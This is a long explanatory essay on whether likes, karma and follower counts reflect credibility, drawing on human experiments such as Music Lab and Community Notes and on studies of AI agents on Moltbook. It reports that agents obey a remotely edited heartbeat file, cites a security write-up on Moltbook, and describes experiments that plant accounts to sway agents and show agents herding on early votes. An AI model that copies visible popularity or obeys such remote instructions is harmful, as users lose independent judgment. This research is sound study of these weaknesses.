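1. Raters judge quality, so that a like means roughly "this is sound".
2. They are able to judge it.
3. They judge independently of one another.
4. Readers use the score only for the matter that the raters judged.

People often endorse content without considering whether it is accurate, even when they could judge it correctly. In *Shifting Attention to Accuracy Can Reduce Misinformation Online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) asked some Americans whether true and false news headlines were accurate and others whether they would consider sharing them. One false headline claimed that more than 500 members of a migrant caravan had been arrested with suicide vests. About 16 percent of Republicans rated it accurate, but about 51 percent said they would consider sharing it.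 Many of the would-be sharers could presumably have recognized it as false if asked. Users aren't asked to judge accuracy before they like a post either, and liking takes even less thought than sharing.

In *Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues asked ordinary Americans to rate the accuracy of news stories from the headline and opening sentence. Politically balanced groups of around a dozen people agreed with professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, though the fact-checkers often disagreed. General news is also easier for a lay crowd to judge than a technical subject such as cracked concrete, where most voters may well have less than a 50 percent chance of being right, too low for Condorcet's jury theorem to favor the majority.

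The third premise fails on any site that shows raters the earlier votes before they cast their own. It also fails, less obviously, because followers see more of an account's posts than other people do, so the account's likes come largely from people who had already decided they liked it. The animal account's two thousand likes partly reflect how many of its fans were online that evening.

The fourth premise fails when readers apply a score to another subject, for example by trusting someone's tax advice because of 52 points earned on databases. A site can help by collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, as the Regret model does. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that lets AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they deal with. A rater gives an overall mark between 0 and 1 and can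 add marks on seven dimensions, such as accuracy, speed, cost and safety. The overall mark goes into a beta estimate with a half-life of three days, and Cairn reports a confidence value with the result so that an unrated tool doesn't look like a mediocre one.

### What a follower count measures

The best-known test of follower counts is *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (2010), by Cha, Haddadi and colleagues. It drew on data from about 55 million accounts and nearly two billion follow links, and ranked some six million active users by number of followers, by how often others retweeted them and by how often others mentioned them. Across all active users, the rankings by followers and by retweets had a correlation of about 0.55, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the tenth of users with the most followers, the correlation was about 0.12.

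Ranking all users by followers and by retweets gave similar results largely because huge numbers of users had few followers and no retweets, so they nearly tied at the bottom of both rankings. Among accounts with many followers, the follower count predicted very little about whether people retweeted them. Cha and colleagues called this the million follower fallacy, a phrase they took from the blogger Adi Avnit, who had noticed that many people follow back out of politeness.

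A retweet isn't a sign of truth either, so the study tests only whether follower counts indicate influence. It still weakens the argument from popularity to credibility, at an earlier step than the four premises. Someone who followed an account years ago may no longer read it.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) came closer to measuring credibility in *The Spread of True and False News Online*. They traced how about 126,000 stories, each judged true or false by fact-checking organisations, spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The false stories were about 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, but the people who spread them tended to have slightly fewer followers than those who spread true ones. The two groups' follower counts overlapped a great deal, so they would be little help in judging a single account.

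### How Moltbook's agents learn to vote

Researchers who study how people vote online have to guess what a like meant. They can test the first premise more directly on Moltbook, the network for AI agents, because anyone can read the instructions its raters receive.

An agent joins Moltbook when its owner tells it to. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, described the procedure in the site's first days. The home page gives visitors a line of text to send to their agent, with instructions to read and follow Moltbook's skill file. A skill is a file of plain-language instructions that gives an agent a new ability. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an AI agent working in the background on its owner's computer. Its scheduler, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. The skill file has the agent add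 a step to that checklist, in which it fetches the current heartbeat file from Moltbook's server and follows the instructions. The agent then looks at the feed and may comment or post before going idle again.

Whoever runs Moltbook can change the behaviour of most of its members by editing one instruction file. *Form Without Function* compared 41 archived versions of the instruction files with what the agents did. It found that when the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of first-day actions fell from about 33 to 4.

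The skill file recommended upvoting good posts, but the heartbeat file, which serves as the agents' checklist, did not include this step until a redesign around March 1, 2026. The new version told agents to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". The study concludes that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist, but the evidence for voting is thin. In the four days of data after the redesign, the share of comments with at least one upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, while the share of posts with at least one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent.

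The wording of the new step matters more for the first premise. The step is worded as a question about what agents enjoy, so an agent that follows it will upvote an entertaining falsehood and skip a dull correction.

After an upvote, Moltbook's server sends the agent the author's name and suggests following them, according to a copy of the skill file on skills.sh, a directory of agent skills. In the same file, Moltbook tells agents that following "should be RARE" and that they must first have seen several of the author's posts. Moltbook relaxed this warning on February 25 and later told agents not to be shy about following, so a follow given in early February had met a stricter standard than one given in late March.

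Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced on March 10 that it was buying Moltbook and that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join its AI division (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). The site is still running, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) tracked its activity until October 6. By then, the number of agents active in a given week had fallen by more than nine-tenths from a peak of about 124,000. Agents were still writing roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents a day were becoming active. Moltbook's claim of over 1.5 million registered agents was always a poor guide to its size, because people could create accounts in bulk. Only about 185,000 agents posted or commented in the first eight months.

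### What votes and karma track on Moltbook

*Form Without Function* covers the first 40 days, with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. If votes reflected quality, something about a post's content should predict its upvotes. Word count correlated with upvotes at 0.06, accounting for less than half a percent of the variation, and the presence of a link correlated at 0.02. The number of comments had a stronger correlation, 0.32, which the researchers attribute to visibility. An upvoted post rises in the feed, more agents see it, and some of them comment or vote.

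Length is a crude measure of quality, since a long post may be mostly padding, so a low correlation between length and upvotes would not by itself show that voters were careless. In the same data, 17 percent of posts of up to ten words got some response, compared with 85 percent of posts of more than 500 words. The correlation can be low despite this difference because more than half of all posts had no upvotes and a few had thousands, and an ordinary correlation depends heavily on those few. Length seems to have affected whether a post got noticed, but not how many upvotes it went on to get.

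The correlation between an agent's karma and the number of posts and comments it had written was only 0.05, though karma should reflect what an agent has done. The account with the most karma had 235,000 points and four posts. Upvotes on those posts can't account for the total, because the most upvoted post in the dataset had 7,858 upvotes, and four posts that successful would have earned about 31,000. Comments are an unlikely source for the rest, because all the comments on the site together received only about 850,000 upvotes. The study concludes that somebody allocated the karma from outside the voting system. That seems likely, although votes on posts deleted before the crawl could explain part of it.

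Very few accounts held most of the karma, and the median agent had one point. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality, from 0 when everyone holds the same amount to nearly 1 when one member holds everything. The coefficient for karma is 0.966 in the study's main text but 0.935 in its summary of the findings and in a chart. Both values are near the maximum.

Chard and colleagues measured quality more directly in a trial of Cairn. They took the 5,000 agents that commented most on Moltbook, picked three comments by each, and had a language model score every comment against a written guide. About 73 percent of the agents averaged above 0.65 out of 1, and about 10 percent averaged below 0.35. The low-scoring agents were mostly lazy or self-promoting rather than hostile, with fair scores for good faith and very low scores for reasoning. Agents' scores were almost uncorrelated with their upvotes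 (0.03) and karma (0.02). Median karma was 117 for agents below 0.35 and 116 for those above 0.65.

A second model re-marked 3,306 of the comments, and its marks had a correlation of 0.85 with the first model's. Both models worked from the text, so they could detect poor reasoning but would probably miss a well-written false statement. They also marked only comments, whereas about four-fifths of the upvotes in the site's first 40 days went to posts, and an agent's posts might be much better than its comments. Despite these limitations, this is the best evidence so far that votes on Moltbook fail the first premise.

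Upvotes tend to follow the author's standing. De Marzo and colleagues found that a post's upvotes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with its author's karma and 0.46 with the author's follower count, but only 0.32 with the number of comments on the post. The karma correlation is partly circular, since upvotes on a post add to its author's karma. The follower correlation avoids this problem, but followed authors appear in more feeds, so it may reflect exposure as much as deference. The number of followers that an agent's owner had on X was slightly negatively correlated with upvotes (−0.11), though most owners had no recorded followers.

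### A disagreement about karma and followers

In a smaller study, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) collected 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments and found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers. They interpret this as confirming that karma is a robust indicator of trust among agents, who prefer to follow others with a proven record. *Form Without Function*, however, reports a correlation of 0.001 between the same two quantities.

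Much of the gap probably comes from who was in each sample. Ting and colleagues had hoped to collect 10,000 posts, but limits on access to Moltbook's data left them with fewer. The average number of links per agent and the density of their network imply that it contained only about 380 agents, all active enough to turn up in a small sample of posts and comments. The larger study had more than 108,000 profiles, and the typical one had a single point of karma. The average was 29 points, which implies a total of roughly three million, and the top five accounts held 551,000 of that. If those five had few followers, they alone could bring the correlation almost to zero. As with the Twitter users of 2010, the correlation depends on which accounts the researchers include, and 0.43 may be a fair figure for agents that take part regularly.

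A bigger sample wouldn't make the 0.43 correlation between karma and followers evidence of trust. Ting and colleagues measured votes and follows but didn't check whether the agents with high karma said true things or kept their promises, so the data can't show that followers were rewarding reliability. Visibility alone would produce the same pattern, because an agent that many others see will collect more votes and more follows. Moltbook's server also links the two by suggesting a follow straight after an upvote. Ting and colleagues attribute the weak correlation between posting often and having followers (0.25) to a filter that agents have developed against noise, but agents may simply not have seen most of the posts.

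*Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by the security research group Zenity Labs, describes a fault in how the site counted votes, which is another reason to distrust the upvote totals. A second upvote from the same agent cancelled its first. Many human forums work this way without harm because people can see that they have already voted. Moltbook's agents woke every half hour and fetched the same top posts, some of which stayed in place for more than two weeks. An agent that liked a post on two visits left its total unchanged, and one that liked it on three visits added one, while each extra comment counted in full.

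Cancelled votes may help explain a difference between Reddit and Moltbook that De Marzo and colleagues could not account for. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. The researchers tested four explanations, including the author's standing and the possibility that quarrelsome threads attract replies without approval, and rejected all of them. They did not test cancelled votes, which would produce this kind of gap because agents revisit the busiest threads most. The pattern lasted for eight months, however, so the vote-cancelling fault can be the whole explanation only if Moltbook left it in place that long.

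### Rewarding agreement between opponents

A site can give some likes more weight than others, or not count likes at all, and look for approval that raters' loyalties don't explain. Community Notes, on X (formerly Twitter), is the largest system built on that idea. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only when raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

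The system began in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out its mathematics in *Birdwatch*. The program tries to predict the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$, where 1 is helpful, 0.5 is somewhat helpful and 0 is not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, and $i_u$ measures how generous the rater is in general. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's score is $i_n$, the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and viewpoint. In the published version, a note generally needed a score of at least 0.40 to appear.

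The program places people on the scale using only their ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. It searches for the set of numbers that best fits the ratings, so two people end up close together if they have tended to rate the same notes the same way. The search also penalizes large values, and the penalty on the $i$ terms is five times as heavy as the one on the $f$ terms. The program therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can, and only the remainder counts in a note's favor.

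Suppose that 100 raters sit at +1 on the scale and 20 sit at −1, that all are equally generous, and that the baseline is 0.3. Leaving out the penalty, two notes might come out like this:

| | Helpful, of 100 at +1 | Helpful, of 20 at −1 | Share of all raters | Viewpoint $f_n$ | Score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 95 | 2 | 81% | 0.425 | 0.225 |
| Note 2 | 75 | 15 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

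The average rating of Note 1 is 0.95 on one side and 0.10 on the other. The midpoint is 0.525, and subtracting the baseline leaves a score of 0.225. Half the gap, 0.425, becomes the note's viewpoint. Note 2 averages 0.75 on each side, so its viewpoint is zero and its score is 0.45. Only Note 2 appears on X, although a larger share of raters liked Note 1. Another thousand raters at +1 who voted like the first hundred would not raise Note 1's score, because that side's average would stay at 0.95.

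The formula addresses the first premise by stripping out votes that mainly express which side someone is on. It does less for the second, because two sides can agree while both are ignorant. X addresses ability partly by giving raters a reputation. New volunteers can write notes only after enough of their ratings of other people's notes have matched the status those notes eventually reached. Only ratings made before a note receives its status count. Volunteers whose notes repeatedly end up with a "not helpful" status temporarily lose the ability to write more.

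### How well Community Notes has worked

Most published notes are accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, checked a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97 percent entirely accurate. Notes also affect what people share. In the test that Wojcik and colleagues ran on Twitter, people who saw a note were less likely to reshare the post than people who saw the same post without one. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by a little under half after a note appeared, but by only about an eighth over a post's whole life, because most of the reposting happened before the note arrived.

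Critics commonly complain that notes on X appear late or not at all. In *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had proposed a note that the group considered accurate. It reported that X had not shown the note to all users on 209 of them, or 74 percent. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so the exact share should be treated with some caution, but the scoring formula would lead one to expect some accurate notes to go unshown. When a true note embarrasses one side and that side's raters mark it down, its score stays low however well documented it is.

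Agreement across a divide is still a kind of popularity, though harder to win, and an error that both sides share would pass easily. The formula's scale has only one dimension, so it captures the main disagreement in the data and may miss others, such as a dispute between two neighbouring countries whose residents are a small share of raters. Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated raters and found that a hostile minority of 5 to 20 percent could keep helpful notes it targeted from appearing.

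These criticisms mostly concern notes that fail to appear, while the JAMA result concerns published notes. Together they suggest that a published note is decent evidence, but that readers can infer very little from a missing one, including whether the crowd has checked and approved the post.

### AI note writers

Speed and coverage are the weak points, so in July 2025 X opened a pilot in which outside developers could connect AI agents to draft more notes. At launch, the agents could write only about posts for which users had requested a note, and they could not rate notes. Their drafts had to pass the same test as everyone else's, with human raters and the same formula.

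An AI writer must first submit practice notes. An automated checker built on past contributors' ratings examines them for relevance and abuse. Once admitted, the writer can gain or lose the ability to write notes depending on how helpful people with different viewpoints find them, not on its total likes. Even an agent with 235,000 karma and four posts on Moltbook would have to start with practice notes.

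Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes, argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that language models should write notes and people should decide which ones are shown. They propose using the ratings to train better note writers, but acknowledge that a model trained this way learns to produce whatever raters find helpful. If what raters find helpful is not always accurate, a polished but misleading note could clear the threshold more easily than a clumsy true one. They also worry that too many drafts could exhaust the volunteers who have to read them. A rater who checks the cited source will catch a polished mistake, but one with forty drafts waiting may judge only the prose.

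## How visible counts shape later votes

Condorcet's result depends on independent judgments, and *herding* undermines it. Herding means rating something as earlier raters did because their ratings are visible.

Suppose two agents answer the same question about a slow database equally well, a minute apart. Someone happens to open the first answer and likes it. The forum sorts that answer above the other, so the next ten visitors read it first, and several never scroll down to the second. Those who read both see one like on the first answer and none on the second, and the undecided ones treat the like as a small piece of evidence. By evening the first answer leads by 14 likes to 2. A newcomer assumes that sixteen people compared the answers and nearly all preferred the first, but most of them read only one answer and a few copied earlier votes.

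Copying others can be sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who sees people queuing outside a restaurant. The visitor can reasonably conclude that the food is good, because the people in the queue probably know more than the visitor does. This reasoning fails if they are also visitors who joined because they saw a queue.

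Economists call the extreme case an information cascade and study it with urns. An experimenter secretly picks one of two urns, one holding mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. Suppose two-thirds of the balls in each urn are its main colour. If the first two people both announce red, the third should announce red even after drawing a blue ball, because two reds outweigh one blue. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have announced red anyway, and so should also announce red. The same is true of everyone afterwards. One time in nine, the first two people will both draw the misleading colour, and the hundredth person will then hear 99 people name the wrong urn on the evidence of just two balls.

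### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), ran a well-known test of herding in matters of taste. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Every world started from zero and counted only its own downloads, so each song's popularity developed separately in each world.

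On an ordinary site, a song may have many downloads because it is good or because it got ahead early, and there is only one history to examine. In Music Lab, a song's share of downloads in the group without counts measures its appeal, and the differences between the eight worlds where counts were visible show how much luck affected its success. Appeal here means only what this audience, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, chose without seeing the counts.

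In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, shuffled for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and the same song had quite different shares of downloads in different worlds. The ranked column made both effects stronger. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but the rest could do either.

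Salganik and colleagues note that the result in any one world would have looked predictable afterwards, because the participants seemed to agree about what was good. Forum members are in the same position because they see only one history of their site.

The counts worked mainly by directing attention. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed the data, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. The counts influenced which songs people listened to, but had no material effect on whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

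### Cascades that corrected themselves

The effect of early luck also faded over time. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking in the group without counts. The correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.77 in the shuffled grid and from about 0.57 to 0.66 in the ranked column. It rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the exception, a song that was unremarkable elsewhere led the song that won every other world in both halves.

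Samples of people choosing without seeing counts would have reached about 0.79 and 0.75. Van de Rijt concludes that the correction was close to complete in both experiments. That is fair for the grid, but in the ranked worlds roughly half the gap remained.

In a harsher follow-up test in 2008, Salganik and Watts inverted the counts after a start-up period, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom with the smallest number and the least popular at the top with the largest. The swap put the worse song above the better one in 20 of the 24 pairs, and van de Rijt found that the better song regained ground in all 20. Among later visitors, the best song again had more downloads than the worst, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

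A wrong majority lasts only if an equal or larger majority of the people who see it make the same choice. In van de Rijt's example, 15 percent of people would choose option A if left alone, but by accident 95 percent of the first choosers took it. If later choosers settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's choice, 55 percent of them pick A. This majority is much smaller, so the next group sees a weaker signal and fewer of them pick A. A's share then falls back towards 15 percent.

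People in the urn experiments also gave their own ball more weight than a perfectly rational player would, and the group did better as a result. When about 90 percent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of the next guesses were wrong, and when 64 percent of earlier guesses were wrong, 57 percent of the next were.

Van de Rijt also ran a new, much longer experiment with seven choices between pairs of pictures, texts and pieces of music. The less attractive option started with a false lead of about 110 votes to 10, but the better one still won every time. According to *The marginal majority effect*, which reanalyses this and other data, a group can get stuck on the worse option when the pull of a slim majority is stronger than the difference in quality, and otherwise it recovers. Forum answers of nearly equal quality are therefore the most likely to end up in an arbitrary order, which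 does little harm to readers but may considerably affect the writers' karma.

All of this depends on people still being able to find the unpopular option. Music Lab had 48 songs, so a determined visitor could scroll to the bottom. Van de Rijt sets aside cases in which people never consider something because it is unpopular, as often happens on a busy forum.

Counts can also help a group find what it likes. Van de Rijt suggests that early Music Lab visitors, with 48 unknown songs and no guidance, sampled a few at random and missed the best ones, while later visitors used the counts to find better songs. If so, the counts caused part of the correction.

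### One random vote

Herding could well be stronger in comment voting than in song downloads, because a vote takes little effort and mostly affects other people, while a download is a private choice that benefits the person making it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested for herding on a working news site similar to Reddit, which they could not name. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave each new comment one upvote, one downvote or no vote.

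A single false upvote made readers 32 percent more likely to upvote a comment and raised its final score by 25 percent on average. The false upvotes were assigned at random, so the comments that received them were no better on average than the others.

Comments that started at −1 because of an initial downvote drew more downvotes than untouched comments, but the increase in upvotes was larger, as *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* recounts. They finished slightly ahead of the untouched comments, though the difference was not statistically significant. Muchnik and colleagues interpret this as correction. Some readers who saw a decent comment below zero apparently thought the score was unfair and upvoted it. Readers don't correct a mediocre comment at +1 in the same way, perhaps because an undeserved like seems to hurt nobody.

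Users of the site also mostly voted up, and an artificial vote of either kind led more people to vote. These extra voters reinforced the herding on artificially upvoted comments and roughly cancelled it out on artificially downvoted ones. Taylor's (2013) summary for general readers, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the artificial votes did not seem to attract a different type of voter. The same groups voted more favourably than before, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

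On Reddit, downvotes had a lasting negative effect on scores. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, used a program that randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, then checked their scores four days later.

| First vote | Effect on posts' final scores | Effect on comments' final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 11% higher | no clear effect |
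| Down | 5% lower | 37% lower |

The most likely reason for the difference is how the sites sorted comments. According to Glenski and Weninger, the earlier site sorted them by time alone, whereas Reddit sorts by score. A downvoted comment on Reddit moves down the page, so fewer of the readers who might have raised its score again see it. The program also took its comments from the fastest-rising post on the front page, where competition for the top places is intense and Reddit shows only 200 comments by default. The averages are unreliable because a handful of comments scored thousands of points and most scored almost none, but the downvoted comments still did worse after Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1 percent.

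People are poor judges of how visible counts affect their own votes. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger mention, Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on theirs.

### Herding among AI agents

An AI agent receives a post and its score as part of the same text, so it must either use the score or ignore it. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, rebuilt Music Lab for AI agents in October 2026 to find out what agents do with the score.

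The experiment covered 13 language models, each running 12,960 agents, for a total of 168,480. The 48 songs were newly written with a music-generating program so that no model could have had them in its training data, and the agents read lyrics instead of listening. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent took its turn.

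Each model had 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In the other 16, which had 720 agents each, the agents saw the counts. The titles appeared in random order in eight of these worlds and were ranked by count in the other eight, corresponding to the two Music Lab experiments.

*Divergence* measures how far a world's choices moved away from what the same model's agents chose without counts. With $p_i$ for song $i$'s share of recommendations in the world and $q_i$ for its share without counts, it is

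$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the two sets of shares match. For two songs that are equally popular without counts, a 60–40 split gives 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37 (using natural logarithms), so the measure weights large departures much more heavily than small ones. Hashemi and colleagues first add half a recommendation to every song to avoid dividing by zero.

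*Unpredictability* measures how much the eight parallel worlds differ from one another. Take one song, find the difference between its shares in two worlds, and average over all 28 pairs of worlds. Averaging that over the 48 songs gives $U$:

$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\ \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |p_j(i) - p_k(i)|$$

Divergence could be high and unpredictability low if the results in every world were wrong in the same way. High unpredictability means small early accidents determined the outcome.

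Counts changed the choices of all 13 models. Average divergence was about nine times the human figure with counts shown and about four times with ranking. The multiple is smaller with ranking because ranking the list changed people's choices far more than the models'. The eight models that answer without first reasoning in writing were more than twice as unpredictable as people. With ranking, a song's share of recommendations differed between two worlds by 0.029 on average, more than the 0.021 each song would get if all 48 had equal shares. The five reasoning models were modestly more unpredictable than people, though three were slightly less unpredictable than people when the list was ranked.

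The first 30 agents' choices often determined how popular a song became. The table gives two correlations, each first for shuffled titles with counts and then for ranked titles. One is between a song's final share and its share when no counts were visible. The other is between its share among the first 30 agents and its share among all later agents.

| | With choices made without counts | Between first 30 and later choosers |
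|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74, 0.56 | 0.32, 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average of 5) | 0.74, 0.69 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| Other models (average of 8) | 0.49, 0.34 | 0.87, 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model | 0.31, 0.12 | 0.79, 1.00 |

Among people who saw shuffled titles, the songs' own appeal predicted later choices much better than the first 30 people's choices did. Among the models, even the reasoning ones, later agents largely reproduced the early ranking. For Gemma 3 4B with a ranked list, the correlation of 0.998 means that the 690 later agents changed almost nothing in the ranking set by the first 30. The total therefore looks like 720 opinions but mostly reflects those of the first 30 agents.

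Correction was also unreliable in the models' worlds. The human worlds moved back towards their independent ranking in 15 of 16 cases, but the models' worlds moved either towards or away from theirs, and with ranking the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues don't rule out that the models' worlds would have corrected in longer runs.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, a composite score of general ability had a rank correlation of −0.85 with divergence when the list was ranked and −0.55 when it was shuffled. Its correlation with unpredictability, measured relative to each model's own baseline, was about −0.7 in both conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did when the list was ranked. But the worlds of models that herded less did not always correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one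 to fall as models improve, but warn that harder tasks, direct persuasion and rewards for conforming could bring it back.

### How far the human comparison goes

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a "qualitative benchmark". People in Music Lab listened to songs and could download them, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could sample as many songs as they liked, but each agent had to pick exactly four. When the songs were not in order of popularity, people saw them in a grid and agents saw them in a list. Any of these differences might account for some of the gap, and Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule that out.

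Some evidence suggests that the gap between people and models with ranking is understated. Even in a shuffled list, people tended to pick songs near the top, probably because reading 48 titles is tedious, while most models picked evenly from the whole list. Part of the human divergence with ranking therefore came from a preference for the top of the page. The researchers also let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, which cut the average divergence with ranking from 1.19 to 0.75 but left the order of the models nearly the same.

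Every world contained copies of a single model, which differed only in their invented tastes. A real community mixes models, and perhaps people, and mixed groups may herd less. Even without counts, the copies agreed more than people did. The Gini coefficient for songs' shares was 0.45 among the agents and 0.19 among people, so hiding the counts would not have produced 720 independent opinions.

### Counts in a simulated feed

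Music Lab's agents each acted once and did not interact directly. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) put 558 agents in an imitation of the Chinese network Weibo, where each could read, like, repost or quote the posts in its feed and saw how many reactions each post already had. Agents read without reacting in 73 to 98 percent of cases, but they were far more likely to react to a post that already had many reactions. In the condition with the shortest feeds and no hint about what others usually do, the odds of a reaction rose a hundredfold with each step up the study's logarithmic scale of popularity.

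This is weaker evidence of herding than it looks, because Peng and colleagues varied the length of the feed and the description of normal behaviour but let the counts grow by themselves. An appealing post would attract reactions early and late even if no agent looked at its count. Varying the feed length and the description did change how strongly reactions correlated with the counts, which at least suggests that the agents were not following one fixed rule.

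In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (August 2026), Usman and Williamson tested how a feed ranked by likes affects what AI agents write. In each of 448 runs, 12 agents spent six rounds discussing a question of platform policy, such as whether sites should label AI-made content. They posted, voted on one another's posts and stated their positions. In some runs they saw only the topic, and in others they saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes.

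With the feed, the agents' final posts became slightly more alike in wording. Similarity rose by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical wording). The increase appeared on all four topics and in six of the seven models. The agents did not converge on one opinion, although some of the smaller models kept minority views less often. This comparison can't show whether the likes contributed, because the agents with a feed also read other agents' posts, and reading them in any order might have had the same effect.

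In other runs, Usman and Williamson added planted accounts that argued for one side, and compared the effect of one such account with that of four. Each of the 12 agents saw exactly one planted post per round after the first, however many planted accounts there were. On an opinion scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved the agents 0.06 further than one did in the main group of models and 0.04 less in a group of larger models, and neither difference was reliable. But an agent never saw several planted posts side by side, so there was no visible crowd to follow. Extra accounts are mostly useful for gaining exposure, which the experiment deliberately held constant.

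### Hiding the counts

If visible counts cause herding, a site could stop showing them. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tried this on a simulated network of 500 AI agents, each given a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps of posting, reposting and following, the agents built a very unequal network, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

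Hiding repost and follower counts left this inequality largely unchanged, along with the agents' habit of following their own political side. Agents did become slightly more willing to follow and repost, and the share of follow decisions that ended in a follow rose from 74 to 82 percent. The reasons they gave suggest that many had used follower counts to judge whether an account was worth following, and were less selective without them.

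Showing posts in chronological order worked much better. The most-followed account had 56 followers on average, down from 203, and the Gini coefficients fell to 0.51 and 0.73. But political extremity became more strongly associated with having more followers and reposts, possibly because extreme posts stand out more in a chronological feed.

Larooij and Törnberg describe their basic network as free of complex recommendation algorithms, but half of each agent's ten-post timeline consisted of strangers' posts that already had many reposts. When the counts were hidden, agents could no longer see how popular a post was, but popularity still affected which posts they saw. The time-ordered feed removed this effect but still displayed the counts. Larooij and Törnberg did not test both changes together, which would have come closest to Music Lab's group without counts.

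Removing popularity from the ranking has its own drawback. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which a random order produced the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of uninteresting material. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues describe their own experiment and report that unpredictability is not inherent in social influence. A site may therefore be able to keep its counts if it chooses what to promote more carefully.

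Evidence from live sites is thin. Glenski and Weninger describe Wu and Huberman's comparison of two platforms, one that showed earlier ratings before people voted and one that hid them until afterwards. Ratings followed regular patterns on the platform that hid them, while on the other, new ratings reinforced the old ones and opinion tended to end up either neutral or in a polarised consensus. The platforms also had different users and items, so hiding the ratings may not explain the whole difference. Still, showing a count only after the vote is one of the easiest remedies to apply.

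Instagram ran the largest trial of hiding counts. In 2019 it began hiding the number of likes on other people's posts in Canada, and later in several more countries. In 2021 it made hiding them optional, explaining that some users had found the change helpful while others were annoyed because they used likes to see what was popular. Instagram's explanation did not address whether people's likes had become more independent.

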